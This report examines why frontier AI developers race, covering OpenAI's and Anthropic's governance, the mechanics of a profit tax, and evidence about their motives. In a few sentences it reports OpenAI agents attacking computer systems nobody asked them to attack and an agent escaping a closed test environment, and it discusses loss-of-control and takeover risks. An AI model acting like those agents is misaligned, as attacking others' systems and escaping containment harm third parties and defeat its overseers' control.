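# Why Frontier AI Developers Race for Reasons Other Than Profit, and How Much of the Race a Profit Tax Could Reach

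## The developers, the race and what a profit tax takes

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In late 2026 the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, along with several Chinese laboratories. They compete to build more capable systems, and some say they do so to serve a public mission, with money as a means. A heavy tax on AI profits would make winning worth less money. Whether developers who say money is not their aim would then slow down depends on what drives them and whose money they spend.

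In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that AI companies must slow the advance of their most powerful models so that safety work can catch up. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, pointed out that Amodei's limits depend on coordination across the industry and would not bind Anthropic alone. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, argued for pacing development at about the same time, but both companies kept competing. Profit may be one reason neither slows down by itself, and it is the only reason a profit tax would directly affect.

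### Who owns and controls the developers

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. By 2017 the founders had come to think that AGI would cost more than donors would give. Musk and OpenAI have since disputed much of this history in court, but they agree on that point. Musk's lawyers said so in a court filing, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) gives the same reason for wanting a for-profit company.

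In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit created what it called a "capped-profit" subsidiary, which could take investors' money. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. In economic terms, the cap was a 100% tax on returns above a threshold, collected by a charity instead of the state. Because the threshold was so high, OpenAI's behaviour in those years is poor evidence about the effects of a tax with a lower one.

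On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, removed the cap, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. All shareholders now own the same conventional stock, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. At the closing the Foundation held 26%, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Fortune (2025) described the move to traditional shares as critical to raising the billions that OpenAI still needed.

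The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. But at the conversion, all but one of the Foundation's directors also took voting seats on the company's board, so the people who could replace the company's directors were largely those directors themselves. Musk sued to undo the conversion, and in May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, the trial ended without a finding on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding purpose.

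A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. It can sell shares and pay dividends, and it owes corporate tax like any other company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the board of such a company as pursuing stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the mission in its charter. This form allows a board to give up profit for safety but does little to require it. Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI Group and Anthropic, only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance these aims.

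A tax on OpenAI's profits would fall on all shareholders in proportion to their stakes. At the October 2025 stakes, about 26 cents of every dollar of tax would come out of the charity's share.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is also a public benefit corporation, but with a different check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold Class T shares, which carry no claim on profits but let them elect some of the directors. Anthropic designed this power to grow as the company reached time and fundraising milestones. When Vas Narasimhan, a pharmaceutical executive, was appointed to the board, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust had become a majority.

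Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, describes a single Class F share for an entity owned by the seven co-founders. That share will carry 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, which would mean that the Trust restrains outside shareholders more than it restrains the people who run the company.

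OpenAI and Anthropic fund their work with investors' money and sales to businesses and consumers. The other large Western developers are part of companies that earn their money from other businesses. Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Alphabet, which finances it from search advertising and cloud computing. Meta funds its in-house AI research from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Alphabet and Meta are ordinary listed corporations whose founders hold most of the votes. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and has since merged it with SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company he controls.

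The Chinese laboratories are just as varied in their ownership and funding. Alibaba develops its Qwen models inside a listed e-commerce and cloud group. Moonshot AI is a start-up with venture investors, while DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed it. An American tax would not reach the profits these companies earn in China.

### What counts as racing

A developer is racing when it works faster, or with less caution, than it would if it did not matter who came first. Suppose a developer plans to spend eight weeks testing a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, then learns that a competitor will release a similar model in three weeks and cuts the testing to two. The cut counts as racing if the developer would have kept to eight weeks without the competitor, but not if it shortened the testing because better tools had made it quicker.

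An outsider can see the shortened period but has to infer what the developer would have done otherwise. Speed alone is weak evidence, since a company that expects AI to cure diseases might hurry even without rivals. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants everyone to slow down but will not slow down alone, which more strongly suggests that the company's pace depends on its rivals. Mowshowitz finds the same condition in the S-1, where Anthropic accepts outside evaluators on its own but leaves its other proposals for pacing development to the industry as a whole. The motive remains unclear, because Anthropic would act the same way whether it feared losing customers or feared what a less careful developer would do with the lead.

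### Company profit, personal wealth and everything else

Company profit is what the firm earns after costs. Personal wealth is what its founders and staff gain from pay and shares. A non-financial motive is a reason to race that would remain if winning brought no money, such as fear of a rival's intentions or the wish to make a discovery first. Public debate about AI companies often calls all three "profit", though one can easily exist without the others. Employees of a company that has never made a profit can become rich by selling shares in a tender offer, an organised sale to investors. Anthropic's Class F share, by contrast, gives the founders votes but no claim on earnings.

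A developer's legal form does not reveal its motives. People at a nonprofit may want high salaries or fame, and the head of an ordinary corporation may care mostly about the science. OpenAI's change of form in 2019 shows that its leaders wanted capital, but not whether they wanted it for the mission, for themselves or for both.

Money can also be a means to something else. In OpenAI's account of the 2017 negotiations, Musk asked for majority ownership and spoke of needing $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars. OpenAI published that account during a lawsuit against Musk, so some caution is warranted, but it illustrates the difficulty for a profit tax. Halving the fortune would make the city harder to afford without weakening the wish to build it.

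A profit tax directly reduces a developer's profit, and it reduces its shareholders' personal wealth by lowering the value of their shares. It doesn't change the developer's non-financial motives, but it may leave the developer less money to act on them.

### How a profit tax works

A profit tax is a tax on a company's revenue minus the costs that the law lets it deduct. The tax considered here would apply to profits from AI, on top of ordinary corporate tax, which is 21% at the federal level in the United States. At a tax rate of 50%, a profitable company that spends another $10 million on deductible costs pays $5 million less in tax, so the spending costs it $5 million after tax. The tax therefore reduces the cost of competing as well as the profit from winning.

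Training a model costs money long before the model earns any, so the effect of a profit tax depends on how it treats early losses. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on training in its first year and sells nothing. In the second year, its sales exceed its running costs by $130 million. Its investors could have earned 10% elsewhere, so they need $110 million back to make the venture worthwhile. The table shows what a 50% tax would leave them under different rules, in this case and in one where the second-year surplus is only $110 million.

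| Rule | Taxable amount (surplus of $130m) | Tax | Investors keep | Investors keep (surplus of $110m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year loss ignored | $130m | $65m | $65m | $55m |
| Profit tax with the loss carried forward | $30m | $15m | $115m | $105m |
| Rent tax | $20m | $10m | $120m | $110m |

A company carries a loss forward by subtracting it from a later year's profit. Without this relief, the tax would turn a good investment into a large loss. Even with the relief, only the stronger project is still worth funding. The weaker one returns $105 million, less than the $110 million investors need, so they would not have funded it. The example leaves out a federal limit, under which an earlier loss can offset at most 80% of a later year's taxable income.

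A rent tax falls only on returns above the minimum that investors require. In the example, the developer subtracts its $100 million loss plus the 10% that investors require, and pays tax on the remaining $20 million. The weaker project earns nothing above the required return, so it owes no tax and investors would still fund it. A rent tax can therefore take a large share of the excess returns without discouraging investment in the race. That is an advantage if the purpose is to raise revenue, but a drawback if it is to delay development.

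The deductible share is the fraction of the cost of racing that reduces the developer's tax bill. It ranges from 0, where the developer can deduct nothing, to 1, where it can deduct everything and the state refunds its losses. Carrying losses forward falls in between. The developer in the example waits a year for relief on its $100 million. At 10% interest, a deduction one year away is worth about 91% of a deduction today, so the share is 0.91. If the model had failed and the company had never earned a profit, the share would have been 0.

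Ordinary corporate tax gives large groups an advantage over stand-alone developers. Alphabet can deduct Google DeepMind's costs from its advertising profits in the same year, and Meta can do the same with its own AI costs, while a stand-alone developer has to wait until it has profits of its own. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, cites effective federal tax rates for 2025 of 7.9% at Alphabet and 3.6% at Meta, compared with the statutory 21%. One reason is bonus depreciation, which lets companies deduct the cost of equipment such as data-centre hardware early. An additional tax could remove the large groups' advantage by counting AI income and AI costs separately, but officials would then have to decide how much of a search engine's revenue comes from AI.

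Ramzanali also writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Mowshowitz, using a different measure, calls Anthropic profitable. Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, which Mowshowitz attributes to a rise in the value of the company's own shares that increased the paper cost of notes that convert into shares. Over the same six months, Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. Neither figure is its taxable profit, which generally excludes paper changes of this sort and allows for losses from earlier years. A developer can therefore bring in billions and owe little tax for some time, so a profit tax enacted now would affect it mainly through the profits its owners expect later.

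### Proposals in late 2026

The United States has no tax aimed specifically at AI profits. The nearest proposal is the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which Senator Mark Kelly introduced in September 2026. It would tax the "excess profits" of AI firms, along with AI usage and digital advertising, and spend the money on workers. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) reported that the bill had no co-sponsors. How closely the profit tax resembles a rent tax would depend on the threshold for "excess."

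Other bills would tax tokens or stock instead of profit. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House in August, would tax the use of tokens, the small units of text that language models process. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a tax that AI companies would pay only once, if their yearly sales exceeded $200 million. Thomson Reuters reported that he described it as a tax on their stock, not their profits. The companies would pay by issuing new shares to the government until it owned half of each company. Under his bill, even a developer that had never made a profit would give up half its ownership, though it would owe nothing under an excess-profits tax.

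## How to infer motives from statements and conduct

Outsiders have to infer a developer's motives from its leaders' public statements, some private emails and diaries, and the company's choices. Most of those choices fit several motives equally well.

### Why heavy spending does not reveal a motive

Training a frontier model takes computing power that costs billions of dollars. A developer has to raise money and buy chips whether it wants to make a profit, gain power, cure diseases, or keep a careless rival from getting ahead. Economists call it an identification problem when competing explanations predict the same data, so that collecting more data of the same sort won't show which is right.

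OpenAI's explanation of its spending shows why motives are hard to infer from statements and conduct. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) attributed "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" to a belief in universal prosperity. That may be true, but a company with purely commercial aims would also spend ahead of its revenue if it expected large sales later, as many technology start-ups have done.

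The companies' missions also call for being in front. OpenAI argued in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society. Amodei (2026) makes a similar case for Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks a leading company can do more to move the others towards safer practices, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A sincere believer in either mission would therefore do much of what a profit-seeker would do.

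### Evidence that can separate motives

A statement or action helps identify a company's motive when it is more likely under one motive than under another. For example, a company that cares only about profit won't turn down a contract unless it expects to gain more elsewhere, perhaps by protecting its reputation. The larger the loss and the smaller the side benefits, the harder it is to explain the refusal by profit.

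Leaders may also give up money to keep control. According to Fortune, Altman said in May 2025 that raising money might be easier if OpenAI were a "fully normal company," but that he was "happy not to have" the money of investors who liked the business but not the mission. Turning investors away has a cost, but OpenAI had just decided to keep its nonprofit in control after talks with two state attorneys general, so the choice was not entirely voluntary. Control can also serve different motives, since the votes that Anthropic's founders hold through their Class F share would suit both people who want to protect a mission and people who simply want to be in charge.

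A developer's promise is weak evidence of its motives unless keeping it would mean losing customers or falling behind a rival.

Comparing private statements with public ones can help reveal motives, since people have less reason to perform for a small audience. One such comparison counts against the idea that companies talk about human extinction to advertise their products. Vishal Maini, formerly of Google DeepMind, told the advocacy group Palisade Research that when he joined, the organisation did not allow staff to discuss the possibility of human extinction publicly. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) notes that marketing departments rarely ban their most effective message.

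Private statements can be ambiguous too. In 2017 Page Hedley, then OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, gave its executives a presentation on how a coalition of labs might prevent an arms race. Hedley later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes the exchange as a sign of the split between a safety faction and a business faction. But the account relies on Hedley's memory, and someone who wanted to win for the world's sake would also have asked about money.

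### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much each piece of evidence should count. Suppose an observer is deciding whether a developer cares only about profit or has mixed motives that include profit. For each new piece of evidence, the observer multiplies the odds of profit-only to mixed motives by the probability of that evidence if the developer cares only about profit, divided by its probability if the motives are mixed. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

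| Evidence | Probability under "profit only" | Probability under "mixed motives" | Odds afterwards (profit only : mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 1 : 1 |
| The developer refuses a lucrative contract | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 : 4 |
| The developer buys more chips | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 : 4 |

The refusal raises the probability of mixed motives from 50% to 80%. The chip purchase doesn't change that probability, and neither would a hundred more purchases.

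The result is sensitive to the 0.1 probability that a profit-seeker would refuse. If refusing also brings good publicity, that probability rises. At 0.25, the odds in favor of mixed motives fall to 1.6 to 1, or about 62%. Repeated refusals are also not independent evidence, because a company that has publicly committed to refusing risks its reputation if it later reverses, whatever its original reason.

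A more serious limit for the question of a tax is that a refused contract does little to distinguish between two kinds of developer with "mixed motives": one that races almost entirely for money but has a few scruples about customers, and one that would race just as hard for nothing. The refusal makes both more likely compared with "profit only". Evidence about why a developer races has to come from decisions that affected its pace.

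### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

The best-known case of an AI developer refusing revenue is Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department in February 2026. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic risked a contract worth up to $200 million by refusing to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

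That sum was small for a company with billions of dollars in annual sales. The department's threat to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk was more serious, because the label would discourage military contractors from using its products. Anthropic held to its position, and the department applied the label. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within days, so the refusal also gave a competitor an opportunity.

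Profit could still explain part of Anthropic's refusal to give way. The dispute made the company popular with many consumers, and downloads of its Claude app jumped. Giving way might also have driven out employees who had joined because of its principles. But these benefits were less certain than the threat, and they could have motivated the company only if it foresaw them. The episode is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's leaders care about something besides revenue.

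The dispute is poor evidence about why Anthropic races, because it concerned what customers could do with a model, and a developer can restrict uses while training the next model as fast as possible. Amodei goes further in his second essay, writing that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Giving up a lead would be more direct evidence about why the company races. But Amodei published the claim while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and to assess it, outsiders would need to know how large each lead was and how long Anthropic gave it up for.

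### Promises that became expensive

In its Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." OpenAI explained in the same passage that it was worried the last stage of AGI development would become a race with too little time for safety.

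OpenAI had little to lose by making the promise in 2018, when it had no large commercial business. By late 2026, keeping it could be very expensive. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman as predicting that someone would probably develop AGI during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. Anthropic, whose stated purpose is close to OpenAI's, is ahead by some accounts, but OpenAI has kept competing with it.

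OpenAI's Charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does. OpenAI still competes with Anthropic, but this is weaker evidence of bad faith than it may seem, because OpenAI decides for itself whether the Charter's conditions hold. Its leaders could believe that Anthropic's values are wrong, or that OpenAI will build AGI first. Continuing to compete therefore doesn't show whether a company is racing for profit or because it distrusts its rival.

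OpenAI's handling of the text is more revealing. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the new for-profit company adopt the Charter as a condition of not opposing the 2025 restructuring. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan, welcomed this as a renewal of the promise. It also pointed out that the promise would bind the company legally only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

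Six months later, in April 2026, Altman published new principles that omit the promise. He wrote instead that he expected OpenAI would at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also wrote that OpenAI would be open about when, how and why its principles change, but he did not explain this omission. The new document does not formally repeal the Charter. Still, a company that expected to honour the promise would have had good reason to repeat it just as it was becoming relevant.

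As the race tightened, Anthropic also gave up its commitment to pause training on its own if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, since 2023. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026, the month of the Pentagon dispute, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

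Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge does not show whether it cared only about profit or sincerely feared what its rivals would do with the lead, because a developer with either motive would have dropped it. The decision does make it less likely that Anthropic would put its own caution ahead of both sales and influence. Outsiders would have learned much more if Anthropic had kept the pledge, because a developer seeking profit would have had little reason to keep it.

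### The calls to slow down in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September call for a slowdown, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed placing outside evaluators in every company, having companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, and coordinating with authoritarian governments.

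Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." That argument is weak evidence about his motives. Each company would lose little market position if the slowdown applied equally to every rival, so even a profit-seeker might support it.

A company in the lead might eagerly support an agreed pace because it could help preserve that lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing a share offering when Amodei wrote his essay. But Altman quickly backed the essay, and a company that is behind has less to gain from freezing positions, so protecting a lead cannot be the whole explanation.

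By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each reported a step it had taken alone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei disclosed a delay in training at Anthropic. On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and require proof of adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they did not propose where the first limit should be or who would check compliance. But Altman and Brockman also reported that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the pause came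 "at a real competitive cost."

These delays are better evidence than the essays, because a company that stops alone loses time to its rivals. The strength of that evidence depends on facts only the companies know, such as how long the delays lasted and what they held back. OpenAI's pause also followed a security failure, so a company that cared only about money might have paused too, to avoid lawsuits and a worse accident.

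Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, two months after Amodei's first essay, and *AI #194* listed it among the week's biggest stories (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, so the release doesn't make him a hypocrite by his own standard. But it does mean that his call is a poor guide to what Anthropic will do while its rivals keep releasing models.

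The lack of a formal agreement between the companies is also hard to interpret, because such an agreement might be illegal. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they agreed to slow AI in breach of antitrust law. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had replied that OpenAI would not wait for one. An executive who sincerely wanted to slow down could therefore hesitate to sign anything. But antitrust law does not prevent a company from slowing down by itself, and more modest cooperation has failed too. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that the two companies nearly agreed to test each other's models, but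 the deal fell through at the contract stage.

### Rival readings of the same conduct

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks the leaders race because they are sincere. *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (Cowen 2026) draws on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose about the rivalry between Amodei, Altman and Musk. In this account, each believes that the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI, and that the world would do best if his own company won. Cowen thinks that money cannot be their main motive, because each already has plenty, and that they worry more about losing than about safety.

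This fits the dropped promises and the conditional calls to slow down. Cowen's argument from wealth is less convincing, since rich people often want more and the investors behind these companies certainly do. He also recommends watching spending on computing power, which was still growing during the talk of a pause. That spending is a fair test of whether the companies had slowed down, but it cannot show that Cowen is right about why they had not, because a company seeking only profit would have spent the money too.

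Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues against the theory that the warnings are a commercial trick. His strongest evidence is a record of a debate from October 2013 in which Amodei discussed the danger that superintelligence would destroy humanity. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist, and Amodei did not work in technology. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said he feared that competing organisations would neglect safety and hoped that they could cooperate.

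Alexander's dates make it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears to sell a product. They are weaker evidence of why Anthropic moves as fast as it does. A person can hold a belief for years and later find that it suits his business, and someone who sincerely fears AI may still race for money, for influence or to stop someone worse from winning.

In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2026) argues that AI companies fear their competitors rather than AI. Customers can easily change chatbots, and makers of AI gadgets told him that they could replace their provider with a click if it raised prices. A developer that spends billions on a model therefore can't simply collect the returns, because a rival soon releases a better one and the developer must spend again. Doctorow argues that the companies would like to stop, but a pact not to compete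 would be illegal and would leave the market to cheap Chinese models. Talk of superintelligence, in his account, is a way to get the government's permission and protection.

His account explains why the companies ask for coordination but seldom slow down alone, without assuming that anyone is lying about wanting a slower race. It is less able to explain the years before there were customers to lose. Amodei was warning about AI in 2013, and in 2015 Altman was already writing privately that someone other than Google should develop AI first. Low switching costs could be keeping the race going now even if they did not start it.

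A profit tax that lowers the value of the developers' revenue affects their main motive for racing if Doctorow is right that they race to protect that revenue, but a secondary motive if Cowen is right.

Some critics within the AI safety community think outsiders should judge AI companies by their conduct alone, because statements about safety mainly win the companies influence and recruits. They observe that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all founded with safety as a stated purpose, and that all three then sped up AI progress. They accuse OpenAI of promising computing power to a safety team and failing to deliver it, and Anthropic of giving the impression that it would not push the frontier of AI and then doing so.

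This is a good rule for deciding whether to trust a company's next promise, but it discards too much evidence to be a good way to identify motives. Most of the conduct looks the same whatever the motive, so an observer who looks only at conduct will often have no reason to change his initial estimate of the motive. Private statements from before a person had anything to gain, such as Alexander's 2013 document, can change that estimate.

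### The evidence from Musk v. OpenAI

The largest collection of private statements comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It includes emails among the founders from 2015 onwards, messages from their 2017 negotiations over control, and Brockman's diary, parts of which are about money. Most of this dates from years before the lawsuit, and its writers did not expect the public to read it. That makes it more credible than anything they have said about their motives since, including their testimony at the trial.

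Its main weakness is that opposing lawyers chose what to publicise. Suppose that a founder who cares mostly about the mission writes greedily about money in one diary entry out of 1,000, and a founder who cares mostly about money does so in one out of 100. If an entry picked at random turned out to be greedy, it would favour the money motive by ten to one. But a lawyer who searched 2,000 entries would have about an 86% chance of finding at least one such entry from the mission-driven founder, and would almost certainly find one from the money-driven founder. Finding one would therefore favour the money motive by less than 1.2 to one. These figures are again invented, but a damaging sentence is generally much weaker evidence when someone was paid to look for it.

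Reading a quotation in context helps show what the writer meant. After Musk's lawyers quoted from Brockman's diary, OpenAI published longer passages to show the context, though it was also trying to win the case. The safest parts of the record to rely on are those that both sides accept, such as the founders' belief by 2017 that donations would not pay for AGI, and those that embarrass the side that released them.

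The collection also mostly covers one company, OpenAI, in its early years. No comparable collection exists for Google DeepMind, Meta or the Chinese laboratories, and Anthropic's founders appear in this one mainly as OpenAI employees. Even for OpenAI, what a few founders wanted in 2017 is uncertain evidence of what motivates the company now that it has thousands of staff and outside shareholders.

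The verdict does not fill these gaps, because it was based only on Musk having sued too late. Neither OpenAI's win nor Musk's accusations are evidence of whether its leaders acted for the mission or for money. An appeal would have to address the time limit first, so even a successful one would only reopen the questions of what they had promised and why they changed course.

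## Fear that a rival will build it first

On 25 May 2015, before OpenAI had a name, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not." If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." The email is the first in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

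The pre-emption motive is the desire to build frontier AI before a rival does because one thinks the rival's success would be worse for the world, whether or not winning is profitable. Altman wanted a nonprofit to own the technology, and he proposed rewarding researchers with equity in Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, so that their financial gains would not depend on what they built.

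### From Google to China

Google bought DeepMind, then one of the leading AI laboratories, in 2014. Musk's worry about it was partly personal. *AI Valley* (Rivlin, 2025) describes a bitter argument about AI between Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page in the summer of 2015.

The fear soon led OpenAI to pay its staff more. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each and asked them to promise to ignore other offers. In February 2016, Brockman asked how high to bid for more scientists. Musk told him to go higher, because DeepMind would beat them if they didn't get the best people. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind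 to rule the world philosophy."

These emails are good evidence of the motive because the fear came with a decision about money and speed, at a time when OpenAI was a nonprofit with no profits to distribute. They do not rule out simple rivalry with Page as another motive. Musk also told his colleagues that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, and put DeepMind's chance of success within two or three years at probably more than 10%. If every developer follows this advice, each will hurry to beat rivals who are further behind than it thinks.

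In November 2015 Brockman hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and turn the discussion towards humanity winning, whichever company did the work. By July 2017 his co-founder Ilya Sutskever was telling Musk that OpenAI needed the best results every year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage." Sutskever wrote that with enough funding they had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born."

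Nine days later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and added that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely and proposed that OpenAI move from nonprofit to for-profit in 2018 and become a government project at some later date. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, its own selection of emails, in reply to Musk's lawsuit.

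Musk, Brockman and Sutskever had already discussed the new structure the week before, so China was an additional reason for it. Musk's email is a poor argument for speed, because if China would take whatever OpenAI developed, developing it faster would give China more to take. Tighter security would have been the better response.

### Distrust among the founders

*The AGI Chronicles* (Roose, 2026) draws on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and on unpublished company documents. Cowen's account of the leaders' motives drew on this book. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises the book along with Roose's interviews and podcast appearances. According to VandeHei, Amodei deeply distrusts Altman, and both Amodei and Musk loathe him. Former colleagues complain that Altman tells different people different things.

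Amodei has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, helped persuade the American government to build the atomic bomb, and later fought to restrain its use. He used to give every new Anthropic employee a history of the bomb. VandeHei thinks Amodei believes he is building something comparable and must build it before reckless people do, though it is unclear whether the reckless party is China or Altman. An agreement among American companies could ease a fear of Altman but not a fear of China.

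This evidence is weaker than the private emails of 2016, because most people would rather see themselves as Szilard than as a businessman chasing a competitor. The dislike could also have come from years of competing for the same staff and customers, which would make it a result of the race as much as a cause.

### The argument and its weak points

The reasoning in these documents has four steps: AGI is coming whatever any one developer does; whoever builds it first will gain lasting influence; we are safer than our rivals, or would use it better; therefore we must be first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, criticise a national version, in which the United States must beat China to protect itself. They think their objections also defeat the moral case for racing. Most of those objections apply to companies too.

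Even if Altman was right that nobody can stop AI, how fast any particular rival will go remains uncertain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes rivals more likely to race, because it convinces them that they will lose if they wait. In 2025 the two did not think that an AGI race had begun, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and talent still moved between countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

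The companies do seem to be racing, and one company's restraint would not stop the others. But their history also suggests that trying to beat a rival can make the rival speed up. Sam Altman helped found OpenAI because he feared that Google would develop advanced AI first, and OpenAI's success then made Google hurry. According to VandeHei, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had expected scientists and world leaders to govern the development of AI in a laboratory, but he is now in a race he did not want against OpenAI and Anthropic.

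The same fear has led people to found new competitors. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought its leaders took the risk of catastrophe too lightly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) notes that Musk presented xAI as a correction to OpenAI and Google.

The claim about lasting influence usually rests on a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first is enough. If AI improves in small steps, a developer at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals can also stay close by training on the leader's outputs or stealing its models, which they think AI companies cannot yet prevent well-resourced states from doing.

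The usual reply is that AI may soon speed up its own development so much that a lead of months becomes enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, which would leave it with no advantage to use. A company could claim more modestly, as Amodei does, that a leading developer can move others towards safer practices. This claim is easier to believe, but it justifies much less risk than preventing world domination would.

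A developer's belief that it is safer than its rivals is the hardest to check. Tan observes that Amodei, Altman and Musk have all justified going faster by claiming to be better at safety, and at most one of them can be running the safest company. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes an insider who thought Anthropic was trying its best but said, "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers intend.

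A developer could accept all this and fairly reply that it only has to be less dangerous than its rivals. But checking that claim requires comparing the developer with rivals whose unreleased models and internal safeguards outsiders rarely see.

Racing also reduces the safety that is supposed to justify it. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Skill at alignment addresses only one of the five dangers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list. The others are misuse by whoever controls the AI, a preventive war by the losing side, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines.

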